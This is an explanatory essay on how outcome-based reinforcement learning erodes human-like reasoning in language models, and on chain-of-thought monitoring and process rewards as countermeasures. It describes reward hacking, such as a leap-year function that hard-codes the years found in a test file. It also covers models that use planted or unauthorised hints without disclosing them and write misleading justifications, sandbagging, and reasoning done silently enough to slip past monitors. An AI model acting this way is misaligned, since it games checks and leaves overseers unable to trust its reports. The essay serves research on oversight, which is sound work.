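# Process-based rewards and chain-of-thought monitoring as ways to retain human-like reasoning

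## What is an imitation ceiling, and why does reinforcement learning lift it?

Process-based rewards and chain-of-thought monitoring are two ways to keep a language model's reasoning in a form that people can recognise and check. A process-based reward scores the steps a model takes to reach its answer, not only the answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring has a second model read the steps for signs of misbehaviour, without trying to shape them. Both matter more than they did a few years ago, because developers now rely heavily on training that rewards results regardless of how the model reached them. Before that, models learned mostly by copying people, which kept them fairly close to human ways of doing things.

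### Learning to predict what people write

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the stage that gives the model most of its knowledge, developers feed it an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, in small pieces known as tokens (words or fragments of words). At each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that did come next would have had a higher probability. The quantity that training drives down is

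L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it in view of everything before it. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or success. A model scores well by giving high probability to what a person in fact wrote, mistakes included. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes pretraining as imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by reproducing demonstrations. The same label covers supervised fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of the same exercise on examples that developers have picked to show good behaviour.

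A pretrained model often fails at a hard problem if it has to answer immediately, and does much better if it writes out its working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question can be enough to elicit it, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its model of that name. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it to produce a chain of thought unprompted, often at great length. In such a model, the chain of thought is the text the model writes for itself before it acts or answers.

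### Training on results

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and trains the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final result, not the reasoning that led to it.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a year and reports whether it is a leap year. A test program runs the function on five years, say 1900, 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if all five answers are right and 0 otherwise. The model makes sixteen attempts, each with its own chain of thought followed by its own code, and four of them pass. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* compares each attempt with the rest of its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation:

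Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

The average here is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the text in the four passing attempts, including both the chain of thought and the code, and lowers it for the other twelve. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound or even related to leap years.

Suppose that in one of the four passing attempts the model opened the test file, found the five years in it, and wrote a function that looks those years up in a list of stored answers. The function is useless for any other year, but it passes the test, so it earns the same +1.7 as the three honest solutions, and the trick becomes a little more likely next time. Earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking. The problem is older than language models. *RL, but don't do anything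 I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) mentions a simulated humanoid that researchers tried to teach to walk but whose reward produced a bizarre gait. It also mentions systems that scored well by exploiting errors in the simulator.

DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to fool them in large-scale training. Instead, it used fixed rules that compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against test cases. Fixed rules are harder to fool than a neural network, but the leap-year function shows that a set of tests still only approximates what the developer wanted.

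DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations of good reasoning in between. DeepSeek left them out because, it said, a model that copies human thinking is "inherently capped" by the examples and cannot explore "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The model earned reward only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. Over that time, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other routes. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

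### What the ceiling limits

The imitation ceiling is the limit on a model's methods, and on how hard it optimises, that comes from training it only to reproduce human behaviour. This limit is a defect for anyone who wants the strongest possible system, but it appeals to those who worry about what a strong system might do. A model that only imitates programmers will cheat on tests about as often as programmers do, and in the same ways. Its training doesn't push it to search for cheats that nobody has thought of.

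In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) extend this reasoning to human extinction. They argue that no human being has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator ought to be a good one. They also answer six counterarguments. One is that "achieve X as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a person would", so a learning method that favours simple explanations might learn the wrong idea from its examples and pursue X by any means available. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to account for all of its data, which contain nobody who behaves like that, since even people who work very hard at a goal stop well short of such extremes.

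The answer is persuasive for a system that has learned only by imitation. It does not carry over to reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim that it does. A reinforcement learner may understand perfectly well what people want, but it picks its actions to maximise reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) credits imitation with real safety benefits but finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the ability of the humans it imitates.

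That last claim is ambiguous, because "human-like" can mean three things. A model has human wording if it writes sentences a person could have written. It has human methods if it does a task in steps that a person might take and would recognise. It has human ability if it does about as well as people do. Imitation produces some of these more reliably than others, and a model can lose one while keeping the rest.

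A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to predict the next move in records of human chess games, excluding all games by players above a certain rating. Models that had seen only players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, went on to play at about 1500. If many players produced the games, a perfect imitator plays each move with the average of their probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs and cannot beat the best of them. But the user can lower the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks anything other than its top choice. Near zero, the model plays the most popular move every time, and blunders that differ from player to player drop out. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute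 such failures to a lack of diversity in the data. The models that did improve played more consistently, but they were still choosing the moves they predicted from ordinary players.

Human ability does not limit how well a model can predict text. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on ordinary web text and found that even GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, guessed the next token better. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explains why prediction can demand more than human ability. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a program that predicts it has to factorise, which is far harder. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being human, and that it would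 be surprising if models learned to do it by thinking as humans do. Readers who replied to the essay accepted that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. Several disputed the rest, and one pointed out that a fact about the training task does not settle what kind of thing the trained model is. Still, the essay limits what anyone can claim for the ceiling, because imitation constrains what a model writes and does without guaranteeing anything about its internal computation.

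The board game Go provides the clearest case of a system that predicts human moves better but plays worse. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, warned that human data "may impose a ceiling" on performance and compared two networks of the same design. One was trained to predict the moves of expert players. The other, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, with a win or a loss as the only reward. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind (2017) attributed the success to the system being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

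AlphaGo Zero still rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human players use, though later in training it came to play previously unknown variations more often. The reward for winning neither favored nor penalized human methods, so self-play kept them only until it found something that beat them.

In the same way, a language model's methods may become less human without its wording changing much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, a small departure from human wording that is easy to see. It is much harder to notice when a model writes fluent, ordinary English while pursuing a strategy no programmer would think of.

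### How outcome rewards remove the human element

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, explains what changed. Developers used to follow pretraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Models can hack this reward too, but it is based on human judgement. So nearly all the optimisation pressure on a model, the push that training exerts towards whatever scores well, came from data that people had either written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning lacks this property, because the reward depends only on the result. Any two programs that pass the leap-year tests earn the same reward, even if only one came from reasoning that a programmer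 would follow.

How much this matters depends on how much of the training is reinforcement learning, and that share has grown quickly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that developers scaled up pretraining from 2018 to 2023, then shifted to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of an existing pretrained model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from the later stages of training alone. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports a disclosure by Cursor, which makes programming tools, that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more computing power than pretraining the underlying model. One motive for the shift is that models have less left to learn from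 human data. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton as saying that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that can be gained from such data is "rapidly approaching a limit".

Reinforcement learning still needs imitation at the start. If all sixteen attempts at the leap-year function fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce, so the model must already succeed occasionally. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei explains that a model usually copies others until its pass rate is above zero, then learns only from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of humans. A reasoning model therefore starts with human methods and moves away from them to the extent that doing so increases its reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the pretrained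 model, though Cohen and colleagues doubt that it would restrain an advanced system.

### Why the reasoning is readable at all

Given all this, it is a little surprising that people can still read what reasoning models write. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to a fact about how the models work and two tendencies the models have learned.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can travel up the stack and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can get from a late layer back to an early one only when the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next step. A chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text. The chain of thought serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person doing long multiplication. Korbak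 and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and it applies only to tasks that are hard enough.

On easier tasks, a model often doesn't need to write out its reasoning but tends to do so anyway. This propensity to think out loud is the weaker support, since training could remove it without making the model worse at the task. It has still been useful, because models about to exploit a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Models can be this candid because outcome-based training does not score the chain of thought directly, so they have no strong reason to leave out of it what the final answer must not show. In the leap-year case, a monitor (a second model that reads the first one's reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour) might find a remark about the five years in the test file and catch a cheat that passed the tests.

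A model pretrained on human writing tends to use words in its reasoning much as people do, which Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior." Neither the necessity nor the propensity explains this tendency, because a model could in principle use words as private symbols with meanings no reader could recover.

The need for written working memory is the stronger of the two supports because it comes from the architecture. It will last until the architecture changes or models can do more in a single pass. The writing is readable because models learned to imitate human text, and reinforcement learning applies no pressure to keep it that way. Korbak and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models drifted away from legible English under outcome-based rewards. They also acknowledge that the necessity argument proves little by itself. It shows that some of the reasoning on a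 hard task must appear in the text, but not that the incriminating part will. No one knows whether the most serious harms all require hard reasoning, or how much of the candour seen so far came from necessity rather than habit.

### Four tests for a substitute

If imitation no longer holds a model to human methods, something else has to do so while reinforcement learning continues. A substitute for the imitation ceiling should pass four tests.

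1. It keeps methods recognisable. Human wording is not enough for this. The strategies themselves have to stay within the range that a competent person would understand and could have considered.
2. The written reasoning reflects the behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which reading a chain of thought can fail: the text leaves out what the reader needs, or it contains the information in a form that is too hard to follow, or it is perfectly clear and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. Omission is the gravest, because no improvement in the monitor can make up for it.
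3. It holds under training pressure. Whatever developers reward, training will find the cheapest way to supply, and a model that earns reward for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to produce the look.
4. It survives growth in capability at a bearable cost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that recent leading models can do enough without written reasoning to cast doubt on the future of monitoring. And a method that makes models much slower or weaker will lose out to training that does without it.

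Imitation itself would do well on the first and third of these. A pure imitator uses human methods because it is trained to copy them, and it gets no reward for results that could push it towards other methods. But a developer that went back to imitation alone would forgo gains like the one that took DeepSeek's model from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the leading developers have already chosen not to rely on imitation alone.

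## How can one tell whether written reasoning reflects what a model does?

Reading a model's chain of thought helps only if the text at least partly reflects what the model does. Nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it directly with the text, so researchers have built indirect tests. These tests give quite different results, sometimes on the same model, largely because they measure different things.

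### Three properties that come apart

Legibility is how easily a person can follow the written reasoning. Faithfulness is how closely that reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what the model is doing from the available evidence, which may include the model's actions as well as its text.

A model could clearly explain in its chain of thought why 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not, then write the leap-year function that looks up its answers in a stored list. Its reasoning would be legible but unfaithful. A monitor would see the list if it read the code, but would find nothing wrong if it read only the reasoning.

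Reasoning can also be unfaithful and still easy to monitor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a model that uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. Strictly speaking, the text is unfaithful because it leaves out a step, but any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. Guan and colleagues conclude that monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness, and that complete faithfulness may be impossible to measure.

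In an early test of faithfulness, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake, the model probably didn't rely much on the written reasoning. The models they tested relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others, and larger, more capable models were less faithful on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another method, which is to look for contradictions. If a model argues plausibly that A is bigger than B, and just as plausibly that B is bigger than A, something other than the arguments is probably driving its answers.

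### Slipping the model a hint

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known faithfulness experiments in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, first without and then with a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or made-up metadata that listed the answer. Others were more worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. The hinted answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

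On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Faithfulness also tended to be lower on harder questions.

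Chen and colleagues then tried to raise faithfulness with outcome-based reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding problems. They reasoned that a model that depended more on its chain of thought would reveal more in it. Relative to its starting level, faithfulness at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on the first set and 20% on the second.

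In a further experiment, on reward hacking, the researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it wrote a justification for the wrong answer instead. For example, given a question about what raises the risk of cancer and a hint that the answer was fish, the model argued at length for fish.

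These results show that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a behavior is only weak evidence that the model didn't engage in it. They don't show that the models were concealing anything on purpose, or that a model could carry out a complicated scheme without writing about it. Picking option A because the prompt says "A" takes almost no reasoning, and Anthropic points out that the quizzes were contrived and that none of the tasks was hard enough to require a chain of thought.

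METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built its reply around this last point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, and kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. They also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue stated the answer, while a harder one hid it in an email about a brainteaser, which the model had to solve before adding 4. For each clue, they measured how confidently the model could decipher it without written reasoning. By this measure, the three clues copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model they tried.

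When a clue was too complex for a model to use without a chain of thought, the text nearly always revealed that the model had used it. Among 21,272 such runs, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. Anthropic's stricter standard counts only a mention, and by that standard the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR defends its looser standard on the grounds that a safety team mostly needs to detect the behaviour, which it can do when the model works out the clue in plain view, even if the model never says it is using a clue.

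METR then tested whether a second model could detect when the first had used a clue. The second model saw the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the prompt that might contain the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the clues were trivial, it detected about 99% of the runs that used them. This is strong evidence that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be informative, although the set-up probably helped. The problems were too hard for the first model to solve unaided, so a correct answer without a derivation was suspicious. METR also had to use a somewhat unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

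### Three ways to test a monitor

The hint experiments test one kind of influence on one kind of task. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) covers 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor predicts some property of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) groups the evaluations into three types.

- Intervention tests ask why a model did something. The researchers change one thing in the prompt or environment, as Chen and colleagues did with their hints, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the answer.
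- Process tests ask how the model got there. Human experts list the few ways in which a problem can be solved, such as the theorems that would crack a certain piece of mathematics, and the monitor has to identify which of them the model used.
- Outcome-property tests ask what the result is like. In a coding task where the researchers can reliably check for cheating, for example, the monitor has to say whether the model cheated.

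Some of the tasks involve misbehaviour such as lying, cheating, bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Others are neutral and test only whether ordinary reasoning is visible.

OpenAI researchers compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. This is unsurprising for intervention tests, since a final answer of "C" looks the same whether the model worked it out or took it from a hint. The difference also matters for long-term oversight, because when monitors were allowed to reason for longer about each case, their predictions improved faster if they could see the chain of thought.

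Overall, OpenAI found most leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". But monitorability was very low on at least one task, Scruples, which tests whether sycophantic reasoning is visible.

### Scoring with g-mean²

A monitor can fail by missing misbehaviour or by raising false alarms, and a useful score has to count both. The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it leaves alone. Guan and colleagues multiply them:

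g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The name comes from the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, so squaring it gives the product. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. The monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones, so its true positive rate is 0.8, its true negative rate is 0.9, and its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

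Now suppose the monitor flags all 200 runs. It catches every cheating run but clears no honest one, so its true positive rate is 1, its true negative rate is 0, and their product is 0. Averaging the two rates would give this useless monitor 0.5. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, even though it would be right about almost every run on a task where cheating is rare. Random flagging scores highest when it flags half the runs, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score near 0.25 is not evidence of skill.

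The formula treats the two kinds of error alike, which a developer may not want. It also doesn't account for how common misbehaviour is. If one run in a thousand involves cheating, then in 100,000 runs the monitor that scored 0.72 will catch 80 of the 100 cheats and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be genuine. A monitor with a respectable test score can therefore produce more flags than people can review.

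Another difficulty with intervention tests is that nobody knows which individual answers the hint produced. Guan and colleagues therefore estimate a minimum number. Suppose a model picks option A in 20 runs out of 100 without a hint and in 80 out of 100 with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of the 80, or 75%. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 45% of the 80, it scores 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. This score replaces the true positive rate. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use the same estimate but leave out the true negative rate, because an experiment that shows a hint made a difference overall usually can't show in which runs it made none. They acknowledge that, without this second measure, a model could get a perfect score by claiming that everything in the prompt influenced it.

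Chance can also distort the estimate. OpenAI ran each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without, and originally kept every question on which the change seemed to have some effect. But random variation will make a change with no effect look effective about half the time, and the monitor's score then falls because it fails to detect an influence that never existed. In the original paper, the score on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) appeared to drop over one reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise, because the model had largely stopped sandbagging and there was little left to detect. They now use part of the runs to select questions and the rest to calculate the score.

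### What makes a model easier or harder to monitor

OpenAI varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. This doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's finding that chains of thought that omitted a hint ran longer than those that mentioned it. OpenAI compared models at different settings, while Anthropic compared answers from the same model, where a long text may be a sign that the model is constructing a justification.

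Since more text helped, OpenAI also tried getting more of it by asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought the model wrote before replying, and monitorability improved less when the monitor could see only the reply.

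OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is reassuring, but two runs by one company are weak evidence about much larger ones, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline. The result also concerns only whether a monitor can extract the relevant facts, so it doesn't show whether the model's methods have stayed close to a person's.

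Larger models tended to be harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared them at matched levels of capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The extra computation this requires is one form of what OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

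### Rating the text itself

All of these tests need many runs and careful controls. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less work and that a developer could run routinely. A language model scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. A 4 for coverage means no important steps are missing, a 2 means several are missing, and a 0 means the text contains none of the steps.

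Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the scale with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. The model correctly answers that the longest side is 5, and the marks depend on what it wrote beforehand:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full working from Pythagoras' theorem, in English | 4 | 4 |
| The same working in German, for an English question | 0 | 4 |
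| The arithmetic, without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story about clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Full working, then a switch to an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last row gets full marks even though the reasoning ends by contradicting the answer, because a monitor can read every step that leads to 5. Emmons and colleagues want to measure only whether reasoning is becoming unreadable or disappearing from the text, and they leave consistency to other tests. For the same reason, they rate only correct answers to hard problems. The model might not need the text to solve an easy problem, and when it fails, the text may be muddled simply because the model couldn't solve the problem.

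They checked the method by damaging good chains of thought, for instance by encoding them or deleting a key step, and the scores fell as they should. They then rated five reasoning models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility scores ranged from about 97% to nearly 100% of full marks, and average coverage scores from about 95% to 99%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility and 98% for coverage, yet it mentioned Anthropic's hints only 39% of the time. These results are compatible because a chain of thought can contain every step needed to justify an answer and still omit the reason the model chose it. High legibility and coverage scores therefore show that a reader could have reached the answer from the text, but they are much weaker evidence that the model reached it that way.

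### What the measures miss

In each of these tests, the monitor has to answer a specific question chosen beforehand, such as whether the model used a hint, cheated on a test or applied a certain theorem. Whether a model is still using human methods is a more open question. The process tests come closest to addressing it, but they work only where experts can list the possible solutions in advance, so they can't reveal a strategy that none of the experts has thought of.

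Most of the tests also measure models' default behaviour. Emmons and colleagues state that their ratings do not replace tests against a model trying to evade its monitor. OpenAI adds that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, and that better-behaved models provide fewer examples of misbehaviour to measure.

The most serious gap is misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, such as favouring one job applicant over another, flattering a user or taking an answer the model was told not to use. The chain of thought may then be legible and complete as an argument without showing what influenced the model. Emmons and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases by studying only hard problems. METR's detector did well on trivial clues, but it was tested on problems the model couldn't solve itself, where a missing derivation was evidence that it had used the clue. If the model could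 have done the task honestly, there might be no such omission to detect.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a task, that reasoning can leave out facts that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, then removed single facts from the record to see how often the model still got it right. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason.

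One possible explanation is that the model needed to write out only the difficult part of the diagnosis and could then factor in the patient's sex at the end, in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding the missing fact only once the model had settled on an answer. That reproduced about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have worked by changing the reasoning without being mentioned in it. The models studied had at most 31 billion parameters, and the influences were harmless. The researchers still expect a chain of thought to be revealing when the behaviour requires many consecutive reasoning steps, as a plan to sabotage a project might.

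That offers less protection the more a model can do before it has to write anything down, and this amount is growing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

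## Does rewarding each reasoning step keep reasoning human-like?

Process supervision rewards or penalises the steps through which a model reaches its result, to try to shape the reasoning that a monitor would only observe. If people decide which steps count as good, a model could learn from its own attempts and still stay close to reasoning that people accept. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents this as an advantage, saying that the method trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". How far it does so depends largely on who labels the steps and which of the model's texts are graded.

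### From labelled steps to a score

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution. To build one, developers first need solutions that divide cleanly into steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, got them by training a language model to write one step per line. People then label each step as good or bad, and the developers train a second language model to predict those labels by driving down

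L = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 if step i is good and 0 if it is bad, and rᵢ is the probability of "good" that the model gives after reading the problem and everything up to step i. After training, it can score solutions that nobody has labelled.

Take the question of how many leap years fell between 1890 and 1910. A model might write:

1. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a century year must divide by 400.
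2. The multiples of 4 in this range are 1892, 1896, 1900, 1904 and 1908.
3. 1900 does not divide by 400, so it drops out.
4. That leaves four leap years.

The process reward model might give these steps 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, with the low third score reflecting its uncertainty about century years. To compare whole solutions, developers must combine the step scores into one number. Multiplying them gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 0.54, an estimate of the chance that every step is right. Taking the minimum gives 0.60, the score of the weakest step. The two methods can rank solutions differently. A rival solution with eight steps that each score 0.92 has a lower product, about 0.51, but a higher minimum. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, whose model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They used the product,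 although it slightly disfavours long solutions.

An outcome reward model takes the same text as input but is trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right, and it gives the whole solution a single score. It can therefore reward a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. For example, a model that left out the century rule and also missed 1908 would count 1892, 1896, 1900 and 1904, and get the correct answer of four. A check of the final answer would pass this solution despite the two errors, which a good step-by-step check would catch.

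Developers can use the step scores to select solutions or to train the model. In selection, a model writes many solutions and the reward model picks the best, which improves the answers without changing the model that wrote them. Only training on the scores can change how the model reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one formula, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of its score. The four steps above would then receive about −0.02, −0.05, −0.51 and −0.03, so most of the penalty falls on the third step, which is about 1900. Outcome-based training would instead give the whole text the same credit or blame. However, no step can get more than zero under this formula, so if nothing else enters the reward, a model can increase its reward by writing fewer steps.

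### Two experiments on mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong answers and also reasoning errors, meaning right answers with at least one wrong step. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly answered 12, but one of its steps read "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

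For process feedback, the researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, they showed the same model five worked examples and then repeatedly trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They also trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model, the latter on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. For each test question, a model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

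| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers | Reasoning errors behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
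| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The model trained on final answers got nearly as many answers right as the imitator, but more of its right answers came from bad reasoning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 31.7% if one checker's objection were enough to count reasoning as bad, and 7.9% if both had to object.

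The last two rows give less support to step labels, because training on the outcome model's scores led to about as few reasoning errors as training on the process model's. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can compute the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

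Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Their workers labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the workers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The finished process reward model then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held out of training. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of both the outcome reward model and a majority vote. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote.

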